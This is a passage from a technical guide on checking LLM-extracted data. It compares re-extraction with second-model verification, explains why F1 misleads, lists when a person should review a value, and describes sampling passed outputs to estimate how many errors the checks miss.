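Re-extraction catches nearly all the errors but leaves people to check most of the values. The trained GPT-3.5 has the highest F1 on every field, yet it misses between two fifths and nearly three quarters of the errors. F1 is misleading here because most values are right to begin with. Approving every agent's name without checking it would give an F1 of about 0.94, close to the trained model's 0.96. The share of errors the reviewer catches and the share of values it sends to people are more useful measures.

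Qamar and colleagues suggest re-extraction for critical fields and verification for the rest. Their models are old, and phone transcripts contain many errors that make two correct readings less likely to match. On clean text, re-extraction should flag fewer values for human review. Neither method can reliably recover a digit that the speech recognition left out, because the reviewer reads the same transcript.

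A reviewer that misreads "respectively" as the first model did will approve the swapped sample sizes. A different model may be less likely to repeat the mistake. Reversing the question may also help, by asking which group had 128 patients instead of whether the high-dose group did.

### When a person must look

A person should check an output whenever:

- it still fails validation after the last retry;
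- a quotation isn't in the source, or a copied value isn't in its quotation;
- a value fails a range or arithmetic check;
- the second model disagrees with the first;
- an error could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, even if the value has passed every check.

The person needs to see the source passage next to the value, because a swapped sample size looks perfectly reasonable on its own.

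People should also check a random sample of the outputs that passed, since that is the only way to estimate how many errors all the checks miss. If they find no errors in n independent values, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n, or about 1% for 300 values. Values from the same document aren't independent, so the sample should come from as many documents as possible.
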